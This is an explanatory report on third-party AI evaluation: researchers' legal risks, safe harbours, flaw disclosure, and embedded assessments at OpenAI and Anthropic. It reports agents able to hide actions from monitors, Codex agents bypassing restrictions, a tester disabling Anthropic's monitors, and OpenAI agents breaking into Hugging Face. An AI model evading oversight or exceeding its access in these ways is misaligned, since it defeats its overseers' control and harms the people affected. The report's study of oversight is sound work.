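Most people who test frontier models have no agreement with the developer. They use the same chatbot or API as any customer, or they download models with published weights. Unlike invited assessors, they can publish findings without asking the developer first. But the developer can close their accounts and, in some circumstances, sue them.

### What outsiders can find

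Outsiders test the product the public uses, including its filters and tools. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many weaknesses that outsiders found in released models. For example, some safeguards failed in languages with little training text, and researchers could remove a model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

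The language failures help to explain why the California report counts the number and diversity of outsiders as strengths. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers' staff come mainly from certain places and groups, often very different from the people AI harms most. A safety team is unlikely to test a language that none of its members speaks. Having many testers also helps to find rare failures that a single assessor is likely to miss. A thousand testers who each make 100 attempts should see a one-in-10,000 failure about ten times.

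A researcher testing a chatbot through an ordinary account can't tell whether a refusal came from the model, a filter that blocked the question, or an interface that cut off the answer. The developer may also change the model between tests. Published weights avoid these problems, because the researcher runs a fixed copy and has no account that the developer could suspend. This is one reason outside research in 2024 concentrated on Meta's downloadable Llama 2, along with OpenAI's widely used models. Neither kind of access lets outsiders test a model before its release or learn how well a developer protects unpublished weights.

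### How developers have responded

Some flaws are simple to fix. In 2019, outsiders showed they could build a usable copy of an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint from the scores it gave messages. The fix was to reveal less information through the interface, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, later worked on ways to copy parts of a commercial language model and to make a model reveal personal information from its training data. At an October 2024 workshop, he said that AI still had no settled rules about whom to tell about such flaws or when, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

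The artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney's image generator had what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney responded by repeatedly suspending his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to prevent new accounts. It also changed its terms to threaten suspension or legal action over such work. Southen co-wrote the paper by Longpre and colleagues that describes the episode, so this is one side's account.

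In the third case, which is more recent and more serious, people used xAI's chatbot Grok from late December 2025 to create sexual images of women and children, including images that "undressed" real women without their consent. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) reports that users appear to have exposed the problem before xAI's own checks did, and cites a count of at least 20,000 images after 25 December. xAI promised to suspend offenders, but on 12 January Davidson and colleagues judged that it had still done little or nothing to stop the practice. Publicity brought in regulators within about two weeks. By 12 January the European Commission had called the images illegal, and the British press was reporting that the regulator Ofcom would investigate.

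These cases cannot show how developers usually respond, because a public dispute attracts far more attention than a quiet repair.

### Terms that forbid testing

To test a safeguard, a researcher usually has to ask for something the developer forbids. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. They found that the terms of service for most leading systems prohibited common safety tests, such as attempts to get past a model's restrictions. They also knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to let users appeal a suspension.

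Several developers ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and promised not to sue people who followed the rules. Most of these promises covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to an account, but not problems with a model's output, such as hate speech or responses that went against its safety training. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

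Such terms may discourage research even if developers seldom enforce them. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose to study milder risks or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. This evidence shows that some researchers were afraid, but it comes from informal discussions among people who want the rules changed. It also leaves out anyone the rules deterred from starting research, so it can't be used to estimate how much research was lost.

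American law adds to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits for exceeding authorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them for bypassing certain technical protections. Neither law was written with chatbots in mind. In 2024, OpenAI argued that the *New York Times* had in effect hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright lawsuit against the company.

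The terms had not become much more permissive by November 2025, when Davidson and colleagues compared those of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They concluded that the terms would prohibit research on breaching safeguards, whatever its purpose. OpenAI also required its approval for national security uses, but the researchers found no direct link for requesting it. Their study covers the text of the contracts, not how developers enforce them, so some developers may tolerate research that they formally forbid.

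### Who offers a safe harbour

A safe harbour protects researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to offer both a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue these researchers, and a technical one, which is a promise not to penalise their accounts and to restore any suspended by mistake. In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), which helped write the letter, says the letter also called for fairer access to models.

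After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. Anthropic's disclosure policy remains narrower. It defines good-faith research as testing done solely to find a reportable vulnerability, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

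In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard wording that any of its customers can adopt. A customer that adopts it exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service, promises not to sue or report the researcher, and will confirm the researcher's good faith if someone else sues. The statement covers safety as well as security, but it does not mention account suspensions or provide for an independent body to settle disputes about good faith. Neither Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) nor CyberScoop's coverage of the launch named a frontier developer that had adopted the wording.

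Legal protection in the United States also favours security research. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. The policy also leaves companies free to sue researchers or close their accounts. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still described a statutory safe harbour as a future measure. They added that developers could, without waiting for one, publish testing permissions and promises of non-retaliation on their own websites.

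### Coordinated flaw disclosure

A researcher who is safe from legal action still needs to know whom to tell. In coordinated flaw disclosure, the researcher tells the developer first, gives it time to act, and then publishes. The process has four stages:

- *Report.* The researcher describes the flaw on a standard form. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, propose one that starts by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Only six fields are compulsory. Developers also want to know the exact version of the model and whether the researcher reached it through a website, an API or another company's product.
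- *Notice.* The developer receives the report, and the researcher keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
- *Routing.* Other developers whose models may share the flaw receive the report too. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that organisations subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would see every report tagged "Llama 3.3".
- *Publication.* The researcher makes the finding public, and databases of AI flaws and incidents can record it.

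Current reporting practice is inconsistent. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting channels, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Google's bug bounty covered three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines. Many of the AI researchers they consulted did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed.

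Routing reports to every affected developer is the stage most clearly missing. A method that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, but the survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. A researcher who tells only one company may therefore leave the customers of several others exposed. FLARE-AI can send a single report to many recipients, and several organisations have promised to connect to it. Its designers consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI does not store reports by default.

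### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Coordinated disclosure comes from software security, where it has developed over about 30 years. A researcher finds an error in a program, the company issues a patch, and the error gets a number in a public catalogue so that everyone can refer to it. Usually, anyone with the same version can reproduce the error and check that the patch removes it.

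An AI model is only expected to be right most of the time, so a single mistake may not count as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Its maker learns almost nothing from one missed message, but an easy way to evade the filter is worth reporting. Some outputs, though, are unacceptable even once. Claims of bias are harder to judge, because an unrepresentative set of examples can make a sound model look biased, and a developer can dismiss a valid complaint on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot check.

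Repairs are also hard to confirm when a failure is probabilistic. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request once in 200 attempts. The developer announces a fix, and the researcher repeats the request 200 times without a failure. This would happen about 37 per cent of the time even if the developer had changed nothing. The researcher would need about 600 attempts without a failure to reduce that chance to 5 per cent, and 600 dangerous requests from one account look like misuse. Without a technical safe harbour, the researcher may be suspended before finishing the check.

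It may be unclear how to fix a flaw in a model. The developer might have to retrain the model, change its design or narrow its intended use, and customers often cannot see which version they are using. A fixed publication deadline, such as 90 days, is therefore riskier than for software, because the attack may still work when the deadline passes, possibly on several companies' models. A researcher can reduce this risk by publishing that the flaw exists and how severe it is while withholding the method, but other researchers then cannot check the claim.

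Cattell and colleagues propose that developers state more precisely what each model is for, that software reproduce reported failures automatically, and that an independent panel settle disputes over what counts as a flaw. Some security specialists see less difference between AI and other software. At a 2024 workshop, Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University argued that AI is still software, and that secure development practices would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. Her point applies best to faults in the code around a model, and less to cases where the model itself occasionally explains something dangerous.

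### Could a safe harbour protect the wrong people?

Safe harbours face two main objections. A criminal who asks a model for help with a pathogen could claim to be a researcher, and a careless test might harm someone, raising the question of who was liable. Supporters reply that protection should depend on conduct. Under the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, researchers must stay within the permitted systems, report flaws promptly, respect privacy and avoid damage. Anyone who broke those rules would lose protection when a court or reviewer later examined the case. Brundage and colleagues also reject blanket immunity.

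The worry about liability is weak where the safe harbour is only a developer's promise, because the promise waives only the developer's own claims. HackerOne states that its safe harbour wording does not bind third parties, so a person whose private data a researcher exposed could still sue. The worry would be stronger if a law barred victims' claims or protected developers from liability after a successful audit.

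Judging conduct afterwards works less well for account suspensions. A court can take months to decide whether someone acted in good faith, but a developer must decide at once whether to keep answering dangerous questions, and it cannot take the answers back. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility if those researchers misuse their access. This seems a sensible condition for tests involving pathogens. Requiring it for all testing, however, would exclude many outside testers, who are useful mainly because they are numerous and varied. For less dangerous subjects, a fair and prompt appeal after a suspension may be enough.

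Some tests can be illegal even if the developer permits them. Possessing child sexual abuse images can be a crime even when someone is gathering evidence of a flaw, so FLARE-AI directs reports involving such images to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting them. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear rules for testing whether models produce illegal content and, where appropriate, provide their own safe harbour.

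## Investigations inside the developers

A tester with only API access to a model cannot watch the agents that the developer runs internally, examine the software that monitors them, or find out whether they are speeding up work on the next model. In 2026, METR and a few other assessors began to study these matters with access to developers' internal records, and sometimes worked in their offices.

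METR's investigations inside developers began on a small scale. In February and March 2026, it assessed the risk that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model and fooled or disabled the company's monitors with modest effort, although METR (2026) judged that current models would find this very hard.

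### Two investigations at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

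METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to get round security restrictions and act with all the user's permissions. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

Testing through an API could not have found the gap in the monitors, because it lay in a system that only OpenAI's own staff and agents encounter. The exercise is good evidence that deeper access exposes faults that other tests miss. It did much less to inform the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while everyone else got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the researchers had left. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had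 done so, so readers cannot tell whether the summary leaves out something serious. Some secrecy was reasonable, because a detailed account of a working exploit would help attackers. METR and Redwood both said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

METR's other investigation at OpenAI concerned harm that had already happened. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August, METR published a brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated. After a real incident, the developer can hardly argue that the failure would never occur in practice, as it can with ordinary model tests. But investigating an incident cannot show how many similar failures went unnoticed, which depends on monitors like those that METR and Redwood had just found inadequate.

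### Measuring the speed of research at Anthropic

METR next investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If each model substantially helped to build the next, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, and developers would have less time to test each model and prepare safeguards before a more capable one arrived. Outsiders cannot see how quickly a company's unreleased models are improving.

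The assessment ran for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the findings, reports that METR used about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic also gave METR data on computing power, staff numbers, the use of AI inside the company and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. In depth and length, the assessment was closer to the second AI Assurance Level than the short engagements at OpenAI had been, although METR studied one question rather than auditing the company's safety as a whole.

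METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast that number had grown before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before it)

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in a single year.

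Access to unreleased models affected this result. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still have claimed that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued as before. By his account, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

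METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though it called this figure substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, which can also improve models, did not explain the acceleration.

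Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly served as an assistant. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, though researchers saw early signs that this might change. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that finding because its view of several possible bottlenecks had changed more than once as it received more detailed information. Assessors who stayed only a week or two might have published a view that METR later abandoned.

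### How far to trust the estimate

The figure of 1.9 depends as much on Anthropic's speed before October 2025 as on its speed since. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative methods of analysis, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. If the earlier rate in the example were 13.5 points a year instead of 10, the acceleration would drop from 1.9 to 1.4 without any change in recent scores.

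The index also covers mostly well-specified tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks. METR was unsure how closely these scores track what a model can do when work is less clearly specified or harder to check. The error could be in either direction, since METR also saw signs that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

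Evidence from Anthropic's employees is even harder to interpret. The Indian Express reported that in informal polls and interviews, people using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This was double what staff had said about a previous model a few months earlier. Even if they were right about their own work, the company as a whole could speed up by much less. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and AI makes half of it 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run. The project would then take about 5.4 weeks, making it only about 1.8 times as fast.

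People may also be poor judges of their own productivity. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI tools had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had tentative reasons to think even the lower figures were too high. Its report on Anthropic therefore used self-reports as one piece of evidence among several.

METR's overall conclusion was a judgement based on all of this material. Most of the staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the team. The evidence for some acceleration is fairly strong, but it is much weaker for the specific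 figure of two and for the share that METR attributed to AI.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

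Unlike at OpenAI, METR had kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It used that right in the report's opening lines and included a table of what it could and could not discuss. The right is valuable because, as in Milgrom's model, people can hold silence against a company only if they notice it. Readers of the report knew that evidence was missing, but not whether seeing it would make them more or less worried.

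Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions the same day. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

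The argument has some force. In the economic model of AI races, information about rivals' capabilities makes every team less careful, and a description of what had doubled Anthropic's speed would be more useful to a rival than most capability scores. But a company could also use McCandlish's reason to withhold evidence that was merely embarrassing, and outsiders could not tell which kind it was withholding. Anthropic could reduce this problem without helping its rivals by letting a second assessor or a government body read the redacted evidence and say whether it supports METR's conclusions.

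METR's report gives only limited evidence of how Anthropic would treat a finding that was bad for business. The company allowed METR to publish the finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, which may alarm people concerned about safety and still please investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

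METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The power to cancel an inquiry gives a developer more control over an assessor than the power to edit the report alone. The check would have shown whether the company's spending matched its public emphasis on safety, and few other measures of safety practice are as hard to improve with words alone.

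METR disclosed two pressures on its independence that its refusal of payment does not address. A team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also checked what Anthropic published about itself. Since early 2026, Anthropic had issued reports arguing that the risks from its models were low.

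Anthropic revised at least one of these documents during METR's review. In February it published a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work. METR received an unredacted copy and, on 3 March, a newer version (METR, 2026). It reviewed both and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the newer version.

METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and broad questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all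 of the work. Much of Anthropic's evidence was not public, and *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

By August, the disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's public risk report acknowledged a significant speedup but put it at less than a doubling, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported. METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one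 leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

"Less than two" is accurate for 1.97, but it gives readers a different impression from "about two", which METR thought would have been more informative. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. This is the clearest case so far of an assessor with inside access finding that a developer had told the public less than it knew. An outsider could not have discovered this from the public report, where the statement looked like a cautious estimate.

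METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, together with the longer assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger is serious. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. From her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's safety framework, it looked as though Anthropic had already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

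Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its own thresholds, and a threshold is most inconvenient for a company when its models are improving fastest. METR cannot force Anthropic to change its answer, but Anthropic must now defend that answer to reviewers who have seen its private figures. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed and of where it stood against its framework "in the coming weeks".

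### From pledges to contracts

In an essay on 12 September 2026, while METR was working inside Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Alongside the essay, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment for OpenAI that day.

The contracts took longer. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October, METR proposed its own terms, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in negotiations,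 according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Under that agreement, six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted information. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. The company compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though a bank cannot choose its examiner or negotiate what the examiner may see.

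Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside assessors, and METR has the highest. Assessors in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, so the public will learn its conclusions only if Anthropic agrees. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

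OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their tasks and some of the terms. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. It has also agreed in principle with OpenAI on a second test of the company's monitors.

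The other two agreements are narrower. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests to see what they miss, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training and find faults. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and by the usual definitions it is closer to second-party assessment.

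| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Separate assignments: four claims about subversion (Apollo), one training run and the monitors (METR), alignment tests (Transluce), model internals (Goodfire) |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo may talk freely to approved staff; if others approach it, it must involve OpenAI first |
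| Internal messaging | Not singled out in Anthropic's terms; METR's access to systems is roughly that of the company's risk teams | None has access to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, according to one critic |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Apollo will publish two reports; Goodfire will publish some lessons |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined; METR may dispute redactions in public | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |

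### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected to the assessors' narrow scope. She said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack. She argued that interviews matter because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks highly of the assessors, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention the pledge.

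OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded assessment and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims in question.

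The critics are right about the wording of the promise, because an employee who needed clearance before a substantive conversation with most colleagues would not have normal access. The lack of industry standards is a poor explanation for the gap, because METR had published its proposed terms, and Anthropic had agreed to broad ones, a month earlier. Ahmad's point is stronger, since a team with four precise claims to test and the relevant training data may learn more about those claims than a team with unrestricted access and no agreed question. However, the most serious problem may lie outside the four claims.

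OpenAI's rules on conversations deserve as much attention as the missing Slack access. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that managers cut a safety test short to meet a deadline. Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These rules prevent Apollo from publishing gossip. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what an employee said, and with a short list of approved staff it may be able to guess who said it. Employees who foresee this may keep quiet. The private interviews that METR proposed in October would protect them better.

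Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion in internal use, depends on OpenAI's records of what its agents did. In July, METR and Redwood found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions out of those records. If Apollo finds no attempts, readers will need to know whether the monitors could have missed any during the period it examined.

No dispute has yet tested any of these contracts. METR's November reports do not show how Anthropic's new terms work, because that project was, according to McCandlish, separate from the embedded programme. When METR next wants to publish the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted in November, the company's response can be compared with those redactions. If its "narrowly defined" categories turn out to include forecasts and estimates of progress, the public will still have little to check.

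### From findings to safer practice

The first of the four steps in the race-to-the-top argument has the best support here. METR and Redwood found a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, and METR found an understatement in Anthropic's public report that no outsider could have detected. The company learned less from the assessment of research speed, since McCandlish already agreed with much of it. Mowshowitz was surprised that people were surprised, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said. But the assessment provided an outside body's support, with a method and a margin of error, for a claim that the public had previously heard mainly from the developers.

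The second step works for conclusions but only partly for evidence. METR's rights have generally improved, though they were weak to begin with. In June, OpenAI could have blocked METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol where they relied on non-public information. In July and August, METR could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, but in November it could describe Anthropic's. METR negotiated these rights separately, so the next developer may offer worse ones.

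Apart from wide press coverage of METR's November reports, there is less evidence of the third step. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reacted more strongly that month by suing OpenAI over what he called a loss of control, citing the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He was responding to what OpenAI's agents had done, and it is unclear whether any assessor's findings influenced him.

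The most direct sign of a race to the top is that Anthropic made a visible commitment to safety and OpenAI, its closest rival, felt it had to respond within a day, when Altman promised to match it. OpenAI was also under pressure because details of the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed the public, and the White House Accord later committed both companies to independent assessment. The rivalry seems to have improved OpenAI's promise more than its contract, since OpenAI could match Anthropic's public commitment at once and then offer narrower terms, which mostly specialists noticed.

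On the fourth step, OpenAI says that it patched the flaws and that the findings helped it strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic produced a new version of a risk report while METR was reviewing it. Both are improvements, but OpenAI's remains unverified and Anthropic's was to a document. In his reply to METR's November findings, McCandlish promised new steps to strengthen safety and security. He did not say that Anthropic would slow its research, although METR had found it moving twice as fast and the company might have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

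## Scores of company practice and surveys of experts

METR's investigations covered two companies over a few months. To learn whether safety practice has improved across the industry, researchers have to ask many developers the same questions year after year. Two projects have done this long enough to show a trend. In both, the latest average is lower than the previous one, even though outside scrutiny grew in the meantime, partly because the projects changed what they measure.

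### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. It is the third edition of an index by academics at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. A "foundation model" is any large model that others can build products on, so the index includes companies far from the frontier. Of the indicators, 34 cover the data, computing power and labour behind a model, 30 cover the model itself (including its risks), and 36 cover its use after release. Two researchers score each indicator separately, and the company may then contest the result.

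| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Indicators | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | The researchers, from public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same 100 | The companies, which could add unpublished information |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 9 kept, 36 adapted, 55 new | Seven of the companies; the researchers for the other six |

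The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring companies also grew. Scores ranged from 12 to 54 in 2023, and from 14 (xAI and Midjourney) to 95 (IBM) in 2025.

Much of the change in average scores comes from changes in method. In 2024, companies filed their own reports for the first time and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, the researchers made many indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point by writing that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. Companies that filed their own reports in 2025 also scored about twice as high as the rest. Mistral filed one in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell from 55 to 18. Only seven companies filed reports in 2025, down from 14 the year before, and that drop is itself a decline in openness.

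Six companies appear in all three editions. Between 2023 and 2025, AI21 Labs gained 41 points, Amazon 27, Anthropic 10 and Google 1, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta 23. On average the six gained about 7 points, despite the stricter indicators. Without AI21 Labs and Amazon, which started near the bottom, the other four lost about 6. (The paper gives two scores for Anthropic and two for Meta in 2025, three points apart, and these changes use the higher ones.)

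Some companies clearly disclosed less than before, whatever the scoring method. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta stopped disclosing how many chips it had used and published no technical report for Llama 4. Only four of the 13 companies both tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. Five named the outside parties they had hired to assess risk, but Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not.

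The index has changed what companies disclose. An earlier study of 16 companies that had made security commitments to the White House found that, by the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they protect model weights from theft. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed such measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. This is unusually direct evidence that an outside scorer changed company behaviour, but it only covers what companies say about their security, and nobody checked whether the weights had become harder to steal.

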